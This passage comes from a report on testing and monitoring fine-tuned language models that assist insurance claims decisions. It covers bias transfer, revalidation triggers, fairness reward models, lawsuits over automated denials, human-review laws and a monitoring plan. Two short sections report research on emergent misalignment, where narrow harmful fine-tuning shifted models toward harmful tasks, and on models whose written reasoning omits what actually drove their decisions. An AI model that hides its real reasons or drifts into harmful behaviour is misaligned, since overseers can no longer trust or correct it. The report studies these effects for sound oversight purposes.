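By contrast, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in image models tended to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data did not contain them. A recent review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), also treats such transfer as the usual result. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, studied models that users adapt with instructions alone. It reports that, on tasks such as answering questions, a model's biases before and after prompting had correlations of at least 0.94 for gender, 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion.

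The type and amount of adaptation may explain part of the disagreement. Instructions leave the weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned before. Steed and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which could overwrite much of what the model had learned. An insurer with 20,000 files probably falls between the two, and its model may keep more of the base model's behaviour on rare kinds of claim that the files hardly cover. A developer's bias test is therefore more useful to an insurer that only writes instructions than to one that fine-tunes. Even then, a high correlation doesn't mean the gaps stay the same size, because the correlation would be perfect if every gap doubled.

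### Before and after in hiring

The best before-and-after evidence concerns the second stage of developers' own training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after this stage. The models judged invented candidates whose profiles stated their sex, race and any disability. The changes that the researchers report imply roughly these differences in how often the models selected otherwise identical candidates:

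| Comparison | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black compared with White candidates | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3% less often | 8% less often |

The small gaps before the second stage are weak evidence of fairness, because the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and a model that chooses almost at random treats everyone alike. Further training made each qualification count three to five times as much. An insurer's base model could likewise pass a fairness test because it is bad at claims work, then fail once fine-tuning has made it useful.

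The disability result matters most to the insurer in this example. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family they tested whose data are fully public. In the safety part of that data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender, and the difference was wider for content that argued for a group's equality. The lower share for disability fits the result but doesn't prove the cause, and an insurer could not check this for most commercial models.

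*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions largely preserved the ranking of demographic groups by expertise score. This is compatible with the hiring result, since those gaps also kept their direction as they grew. A test of an earlier version might therefore correctly identify which group does worse but greatly underestimate the gap.

### Models fine-tuned for finance and insurance

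In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Two were versions of FinMA, a model fine-tuned for finance. On the German data, one FinMA version's approval rates for creditworthy men and women differed by 16 percentage points, the largest gap among the language models. Azime and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on financial data can amplify historical gender bias.

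Their evidence for this is weak. They did not test the model that FinMA was fine-tuned from, so they had no baseline for comparison. The German test set contained only 200 applicants, and random guessing produced a gap of 38 points on it. Both FinMA versions showed zero gaps on the US data, but this does not establish that they were fair, since many of the language models approved or rejected nearly everyone. In the default data format, every language model predicted repayment less accurately than a simple logistic regression.

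A Microsoft study, *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found some stereotyped patterns both in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and in a smaller model trained specifically to match advertisements to searches. Specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee neutral treatment, but this comparison, too, can't isolate the effect of that training, because the two models had different origins.

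The main benchmark for insurance measures professional skill. In *Design, Results and Industry Implications*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 14,430 questions about subjects such as actuarial work, underwriting and claims. Finix-S1, which Ant Group fine-tuned on insurance data, scored highest, with 89.5 out of 100, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 85.1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on insurance data works. Two models tuned for finance more broadly came sixth and last, although the last was also the smallest model whose size they list.

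They also call the models' underwriting and claims decisions biased, but in the unusual sense that the models failed to connect business rules with a customer's circumstances. For example, a model might not apply the underwriting conditions for high blood pressure to an applicant who had declared it. They report no comparison between protected groups, so a high score is a reason to consider a model for insurance work but doesn't show that it treats groups alike.

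### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on harmful content in one field makes a model behave badly in others. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. It gave them a coin-flip test in which ordinary chat models lean towards harmless tasks. None of the training examples resembled the test.

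The sports and financial examples reversed this leaning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the medical examples removed it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept only a fraction of the leaning, while a 32-billion-parameter version changed least.

This result has limited bearing on insurance because the training examples were deliberately harmful, while most claim files record ordinary work, and the test concerned harmful tasks rather than protected groups. But it undermines the assumption that an insurer need only test the task it trained the model for. If the claims assistant also drafts letters to claimants, the insurer should test the letters too.

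*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. That training mainly concerns refusing dangerous requests, so these studies don't show that fine-tuning would also weaken equal treatment. Such effects are also hard to measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions and that automated judges scored those answers unreliably. Different benchmarks could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuning.

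Predicting side effects from the data before any training would be cheaper. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts this, but its bias tests use questions about topics such as a model's favourite animal or leader, which are very different from claims decisions. For now, an insurer has to train the model and then test it.

### Training twice on the same files

Two models can give different answers even if the insurer trains both on the same files. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models several times, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. The resulting models were about equally accurate but gave conflicting answers on some cases. For example, two claims models could each match 94% of past yes-or-no decisions and still disagree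 with each other on up to 12% of files, if their mistakes were on different files.

Training many models to find these cases is expensive, so Hamman and colleagues devised a measure that needs only one. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a case inside the model, then compares the results:

stability = average probability for the altered cases − average distance from the original probability

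Suppose the model gives a claim a 90% probability of payment. If four altered versions of the claim also get 90%, the stability is 0.9. If two get 90% and two get 50%, the average is 0.7, the average distance is 0.2 and the stability is 0.5. Under certain assumptions, a high score means that other equally good training runs would probably reach the same decision. The model's confidence in the original claim is a poorer guide, since it is 90% in both examples.

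Hamman and colleagues worked with tables converted to text, and their measure requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a hosting provider may not give. An insurer with that access could check whether unstable decisions are more common in one group. Such a difference would be a concern even if payment rates were equal, because more of that group's results would depend on chance variation between training runs.

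### Changes that require a new test

A deployment can also change while the model's weights stay the same, so Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, warned regulators that approving a model may not amount to approving the deployment. According to the NAIC's minutes, he said a system could include memory, permissions, instructions and tools. He also described "revalidation triggers", changes that a company decides in advance will lead to another review.

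The format of the input data can also affect discrimination, which is easy to overlook. Azime and colleagues gave models the same loan applications as lists of fields and as ordinary sentences, such as one about a 32-year-old woman who wants a 48-month loan. Some of the more natural formats improved accuracy but widened the gap between men and women. Adding eight solved examples to the instructions produced gaps of more than 10 points in some formats on the Ghanaian data. Agarwal and colleagues, who ran the mortgage audit, list rerunning it in each model's own chat format as the first step for future work.

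*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that an audit can overstate or understate a gap between groups if its cases don't represent the people the system serves. An insurer that expands into a new state may therefore need to test its system again, even if the system hasn't changed.

The table gives a reasonable set of triggers for the claims assistant:

| Change | Do the weights change? | What to test again |
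|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the base model | Yes | Everything, after repeating the fine-tuning |
| The insurer fine-tunes again, even on the same files | Yes | Everything |
| New instructions, examples or answer settings | No | The saved counterfactual pairs and old claims |
| A new document format or scanner | No | The same files in the new format, and extraction errors by group |
| New documents for retrieval, such as a revised manual | No | Claims to which the new passages apply |
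| Memory between cases | No | Whether earlier files affect later recommendations |
| New tools or permissions | No | The whole process, including the actions it takes |
| A new region, product or group of customers | No | Outcomes among the new claimants |

Counterfactual testing relies on the model reading each copy of a file afresh, which it would not do if it remembered earlier copies. If the model can use tools, a skewed recommendation can become a skewed payment. Imsirovic cited a UK AI Security Institute review of more than 177,000 agent tools, in which the share of usage going to tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter to 65% in 16 months.

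Running every test after every edit to the instructions would be impractical, so the insurer could run a short screen of 200 saved pairs after minor changes. If 4% of recommendations flip, the screen would reliably catch a net shift of about 4 points but not one of 2 points. The insurer should compare each result with the last fully tested version. Otherwise, ten small changes could each pass but together produce a large shift.

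Vendors will sometimes update a model without warning. An insurer can require notice by contract, but it can also rerun the same files every month and check whether more answers have changed than chance would explain. This would let the insurer detect an unannounced update, but not identify what the vendor had changed.

### Instructions and better training data

When a system fails a test, the easiest remedy is to instruct it to ignore protected traits, which an insurer can try in an afternoon. The previous section described one study in which such instructions worked well and a mortgage audit in which they sometimes widened the gap. Newer results are also mixed. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested advice on matters such as salaries in India, found that a fairness instruction reduced bias in many models but increased it in others. The Apple researchers tried several kinds of instruction, and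 none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. An insurer that adds an instruction should therefore treat the result as a new version and test it.

Correcting the training data takes more work. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared fine-tuning on a full set of tabular data with putting a few examples in the instructions. Fine-tuning was significantly fairer in 72.2% of the comparisons, and applying established bias-reduction methods to the data first improved fairness further. This seems to conflict with Steed and colleagues' result, but they only rebalanced or removed training examples.

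In the back pain example, the insurer would have to correct the decisions themselves. Independent reviewers could decide the disputed claims again without knowing the claimant's name or clinic. If they approved half of the claims in each group, the payment rate would be 50% at both clinics, and the clinic would no longer help the model predict the decision. At half an hour per claim, reviewing 2,000 claims would take 1,000 hours. The insurer would then have to fine-tune and test the model again.

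### Scoring the model's reasoning

A fairness reward model is a second, smaller model that scores the main model's written reasoning. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained one on 255,000 reasoning steps about questions from BBQ, the stereotype test that some developers report in their system cards. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each step as biased or unbiased. On a sample of 100 steps, its labels matched human judgements 75% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

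To reach a decision, the main model works through the case 32 times. The reward model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, averages the scores for each attempt, and turns the average into a voting weight:

weight ∝ exp(score / 0.2)

In one example from Hall and colleagues, an attempt that avoided racial generalisations scored 0.931 and one that relied on them scored 0.699. The fairer attempt therefore has about 3.2 times the weight. If 20 attempts at a claim scored 0.699 and recommended denial, while 12 scored 0.931 and recommended payment, a majority vote would deny the claim, but the weighted vote would favour payment by about 38 to 20.

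Hall and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. When predicting whether defendants would reoffend, it reduced the difference in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25–75% without losing accuracy. It narrowed gaps by up to 40% when moderating online comments and by more than 20% when identifying people's occupations. Simply instructing the model to be fair helped in some cases but substantially reduced accuracy. The remaining gaps could be large. For comments that mentioned religion, the reward model reduced a gap of over 60 points by more than 10.

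The main cost is computing. At 2 cents per attempt, processing 100,000 claims costs $2,000 with one attempt each and $64,000 with 32, plus a small amount for scoring. Insurance also raises specific problems, and Hall and colleagues did not test the method there. GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a step as biased just because it named a group, even when the step repeated a fact from the file. Disability claims can't be assessed without mentioning disability, so a reward model trained on such labels might penalise sound reasoning. The reward model also gives every step equal weight. In one case, an attempt that mentioned a stereotype and then set it aside scored 0.744, while one that relied on the stereotype scored 0.745.

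A more basic limit is that a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a search for such omitted influences, which found an unstated preference for women in hiring in five of seven models. The unstated influences on hiring changed acceptance rates by 3–5 percentage points. If the claims assistant relied on the clinic but wrote only about the missing scan, a reward model would have no mention of the clinic to penalise.

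### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

An insurer can also look for a different model that performs as well with a smaller gap. Repeated fine-tuning produces different models of similar accuracy, so the insurer could train ten versions with different seeds, corrected files or settings, and choose the one with the smallest gap. It should then test that version on files it hasn't used before, because the smallest of ten measured gaps is partly due to chance.

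Claimants have a harder task. Under US employment law, someone who challenges a justified practice must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, usually without the employer's data, model or computing budget. Cen and colleagues designed their method for this situation. The claimant trains small models to minimise a combined penalty:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

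A higher λ (lambda) puts more emphasis on closing the gap. The claimant can vary λ to plot the lowest error achievable at each size of gap, a curve known as a Pareto frontier. A formula then predicts how the curve would move for a model as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 12 points, and the predicted curve reaches the same error at a gap of 7 points, the claimant can argue that the company could have cut the gap by 5 points without losing accuracy.

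The company would have to hand over test data, a small sample of its training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. This discloses much less than handing over the model, which companies often protect as a trade secret. The method is also meant to err in the company's favour, because small models rarely reach the best possible combination of error and gap.

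Fitting the formula requires at least seven models because it has seven unknown constants. In their experiments, Cen and colleagues trained three models for each of 100 values of λ. Several different curves fitted the results about equally well, so opposing experts could disagree about which one to use. The simulated data consisted of 10,000 people with 20 numerical characteristics each, so the method's accuracy on claim letters is unknown. For a fine-tuned model, it is also unclear whether the amount of training data should include only the insurer's 20,000 files or also the developer's trillions of tokens.

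New York's circular letter makes insurers responsible for the search in underwriting and pricing, so a New York insurer could use the same method to judge whether a larger search is worth the money. But the method measures the gap by statistical parity, which would count unequal payment rates as a fault even if one group had more valid claims. It also shows only that a better model probably exists, so the insurer would still have to train that model and test it in its own deployment.

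## Observation of automated claims decisions in use

An insurer that has tested its claims assistant on saved files still has to learn what happens to real claimants when examiners, deadlines and appeals also affect the outcome. The best public evidence on automated claims decisions in use comes from lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Cigna and State Farm. All three concern older kinds of software than generative language models, and no court appears to have decided whether the main allegations are true.

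### Why claims are harder to compare than applications

A life insurer can compare applicants who asked for the same $500,000 policy, but claimants have different injuries, houses and cars, and what each is owed depends on the loss and the policy's wording. If an insurer pays group A an average of $9,000 and group B $7,000, it may have underpaid B, or B's losses may have been smaller. The insurer can't use its own loss estimates to tell which is true if the system being tested helped produce them.

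Claims also have more possible outcomes than approval and denial:

| Outcome | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Share of claims denied | A token payment counts as an approval |
| Amount | Payment divided by an independent estimate of the loss | Someone has to make the estimate |
| Delay | Share of claims still open after 30, 60 and 90 days | Some claims really are more complicated |
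| Extra demands | Requests for documents or examinations per claim | Some requests help the claimant |
| Fraud referral | Share referred, and share of referrals confirmed | Nobody investigates the other claims |
| End of benefits | Months paid before the insurer stops | People recover at different speeds |

The table measures delay by counting open claims because the average time to close a claim leaves out the people who wait longest. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B filed claims 60 days ago. The insurer has closed 90 of A's claims and 60 of B's, taking an average of 20 days in both groups. That average leaves out the 40 people in B who are still waiting, compared with 10 in A.

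Fraud referrals are even harder to assess for discrimination. Suppose a system refers 100 of group A's 5,000 claims and 200 of group B's 5,000, and investigators confirm fraud in 20 of the referrals from each group. That is 20% of A's referrals but only 10% of B's, which suggests that the system refers B's claims on weaker evidence. But the rates can differ even if the system applies the same standard to both groups, for instance because A's frauds are more obvious.

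### What appeals reveal

Successful appeals are the most visible sign of wrong denials. They are the source of a widely quoted claim that nH Predict, a tool UnitedHealth uses in managing nursing care, has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces the figure to the lawsuit against the company. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

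If those rates applied to 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Assuming that every appeal reached the right answer, the insurer wrongly denied between 180 and 99,980 claims, an error rate of anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, and some of them win because they send new evidence.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, give a narrower range. Potter reports that these plans denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That makes about 307,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all denials.

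Appeals can also reverse the apparent direction of a gap in wrongful denials between groups. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 200 of the denials in A and 300 of those in B are wrong. If 20% of the wrongly denied claimants in A appeal and win, but only 10% of those in B do, the insurer will count 40 reversals for A and 30 for B, and will seem to make more mistakes about A.

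### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued the company in November 2023, and other members of its Medicare Advantage plans are also plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care.

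Potter writes that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need. It therefore appears to be a conventional prediction model, not a language model. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as an aid for staff planning a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. About 122 doctors make the denials, and the company states that they decide case by case without relying on nH Predict.

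Even on the company's account, the tool could affect who loses coverage, because coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care. If each review carried a 10% risk of a wrong denial, a patient reviewed three times during her stay would face a 27% risk (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10% for a patient with the same needs who was reviewed once. Doctors could therefore deny more care to patients with short forecasts even if they never saw the forecasts.

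Staff incentives also matter. Potter cites internal documents showing a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. He says staff who missed the target risked discipline. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations about its conduct.

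A judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The company can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool. The order does not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

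The order also cites an October 2024 report by US Senate investigators, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from theirs.

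The plaintiffs could win without answering that question. Under one of their theories of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members paid too much for insurance that promised human review. This theory doesn't require proof that any particular denial was wrong, and the surviving claims don't concern differences between groups.

A trial is at least a year away. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify a class and told both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked the parties to propose new deadlines. Humana, which Potter says used the same tool, faces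 a similar suit. Miller (2025), in *Humana can't escape claims of improper AI use to deny benefits*, reported that a federal judge in Louisville allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract to go ahead.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx is simpler than nH Predict. According to the complaint against Cigna, PxDx identifies claims in which the treatment doesn't match preset criteria, and Cigna's doctors then deny them in batches. Software like this applies fixed rules and doesn't need a language model. Cigna (2025) says PxDx is not an "algorithm".

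Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) made the dispute public in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, drawing on internal documents and former executives. One former company doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours of medical review in total.

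In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the PxDx-related parts of the case for three of the six plaintiffs, who could not show that PxDx had handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients receive a separate letter after every PxDx denial. These three had no such letter and offered no evidence to contradict the statement. This matters for monitoring because claimants rarely know which software processed their files, and nobody can work it out later unless the insurer records it.

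The judge had to assume that the other allegations were true, and on that basis he allowed a claim that Cigna broke its duty to plan members to proceed. Courthouse News quotes him as finding that a medical director merely pushing the button would conflict with "the plain language of the plan."

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two plaintiffs it names proposed to file for class certification by 29 October. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. Both sides are sharing witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, in Connecticut.

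### State Farm and race

Of these lawsuits, only *Huskey v. State Farm* concerns race. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued in December 2022 over State Farm's handling of her claim. The complaint alleges that the company's automated tools for screening claims, including for fraud, subject Black homeowners to more scrutiny and delay. It describes machine-learning tools that score or sort claims, and its allegations do not depend on State Farm using a generative language model.

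The plaintiffs rely on a survey in which YouGov and a research centre at New York University's law school questioned about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork. This relative figure doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 39% and 28%, or 7% and 5%. The survey measured outcomes, such as extra paperwork, that a count of denials would miss, but customers couldn't report whether an automated tool had flagged their claims. Some of the gap could also be due to the type of damage or to human adjusters' decisions.

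In September 2023 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed part of the case against State Farm but let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed. He ruled only that the allegations were plausible enough for the claim to continue. To prove them, the plaintiffs would need State Farm's records of which claims its tools flagged, what happened next, and how large the losses were.

### Regulators and human-review laws

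As of early December 2026, no US insurance regulator appears to have published an examination finding or announced a penalty over the use of a generative model in claims. The Senate report is the closest thing to an official finding on automated claims decisions, and it concerns nH Predict. Examinations are usually confidential, so regulators may have found problems that they haven't published.

State legislators have made rules about who may decide whether care is medically necessary. California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies that principle to AI: a tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances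 and may not rely solely on group data, which would rule out a length-of-stay forecast as the only basis for a decision. It must not discriminate unlawfully, and the insurer must periodically review its performance and outcomes.

Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars companies that review requests for care from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. An Arizona law in force since mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each denial of care individually and use independent judgement. Neither law specifies how an insurer should check that its reviewers use independent judgement in practice.

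The Cigna case gives some idea of how a court might rule. Cigna argued that it had complied with California's older rule because doctors approved or denied the claims. The judge was not persuaded, given the allegation that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't provide oversight. He also held that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, does not expressly override the rule, because the rule regulates insurance. State insurance laws still generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal rules largely displace those laws in Medicare Advantage.

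These laws protect patients from automated denials but regulate automated approvals much less. They also concern medical necessity, so they would not apply to the warehouse supervisor's claim for disability income. Her insurer could let its assistant deny the claim without breaking these laws, although those on unfair discrimination and claims handling would still apply.

### Whether reviewers correct the recommendation

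A human reviewer helps only if she notices wrong recommendations. In a 2023 experiment on mammograms, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions presented as AI-generated, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also deferred to the suggestions, rating 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

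People don't always defer to automated recommendations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could draw on other information about each family, which may have helped them spot the errors. An examiner who reads only a model's summary of a claim has no other information to check it against.

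Neither study covers insurance, and a claims department may give examiners less time or stronger reasons to agree with the assistant. Examiners can also leave a gap between groups even if they correct the same share of mistakes in each. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends denying 40 of every 1,000 claims from group A and 80 of every 1,000 from group B, and examiners correct half of these mistakes in each group. They still wrongly deny 20 of every 1,000 claims from A and 40 from B.

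### A monitoring plan for the claims assistant

Suppose the disability insurer's fine-tuned assistant handles 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B by estimated race. For each claim, the insurer should save:

- the documents as they stood when the assistant read them, with the versions of the model, fine-tuning, instructions and retrieved passages;
- the assistant's summary, recommendation and stated reasons;
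- the examiner's decision, how long she had the file open, which documents she opened, and any change she made;
- the date of each step, each request for more evidence, any fraud referral, the amount paid and the date benefits stopped;
- any appeal, its result and whether the claimant added new evidence.

The insurer should store race estimates separately, where neither the assistant nor the examiner can see them. It must also decide how long to keep these estimates and its other monitoring records. Because the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, insurers know that plaintiffs may read these records. Some may be tempted to keep fewer, but they would then lack evidence that their systems treated people fairly.

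Each month, the insurer can compare the outcomes in the table above between groups, among claims for the same type of injury and policy. It needs a strict standard for raising an alarm, because twelve independent monthly tests of one outcome at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years if the groups fared equally. A level of 0.4% would reduce that to about 5%, but the insurer would then miss more small gaps, so it should also test the whole year's claims together.

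The insurer can test how the assistant affects examiners by hiding its output on a random 20% of claims until the examiner has read the file and recorded a decision. Random selection makes these claims comparable with the other 80%, where examiners see the recommendation from the start. If examiners pay about 80% of claims, the insurer could use a year's data to estimate the assistant's effect on B's payment rate to within about 4.4 percentage points. The insurer can also see how often examiners change their minds once the recommendation appears, and in which direction.

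None of this shows which decisions were right, so the insurer also needs to have closed files decided again. Reviewers should see the original medical records but not the assistant's summary, the first decision, later letters that reveal it, or the claimant's name and address. A simple random sample would consist mostly of paid claims, so the insurer should draw extra denials. With 300 denied files from each group, the results might be:

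| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the year | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Denied | 1,200 (15%) | 400 (20%) |
| Denials that reviewers would have paid | 24 of 300 (8%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Estimated wrong denials in the year | 96 | 60 |
| Wrong denials as a share of all claims | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The 95% interval for the difference between 8% and 15% runs from about 2 to 12 percentage points. With only 100 files from each group, the same percentages would be compatible with no difference. The insurer should also have reviewers look at 200 paid claims from each group, because excessive leniency towards A would be unequal treatment too. At half an hour per file, reviewing all 1,000 would take 500 hours.

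Reviewers also make mistakes, so two of them should independently read about 100 of the files. If they disagree on 8% of denials, much of the error rate for group A may be ordinary disagreement between reviewers. The insurer can also test examiners in a training exercise by attaching deliberately wrong recommendations to closed files and counting how many they catch for each group. Examiners may be more careful in an exercise than in daily work, so the result is probably an upper limit on what they catch in practice.

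The plan would still miss people who never file a claim, or who give up after a third request for records, unless the insurer counts withdrawn claims as an outcome and contacts some of those claimants. It would also miss any error that the assistant and the reviewers share. If a doctor recorded less of group B's pain, a blind reviewer would read the same incomplete notes and might confirm the denial. Names and addresses don't reveal disability, religion or sexual orientation. A disability claim may state the condition, but a rare condition might appear in only five files a year. The insurer would have to pool several years of claims for such groups, even though the assistant may have changed many times during that period.
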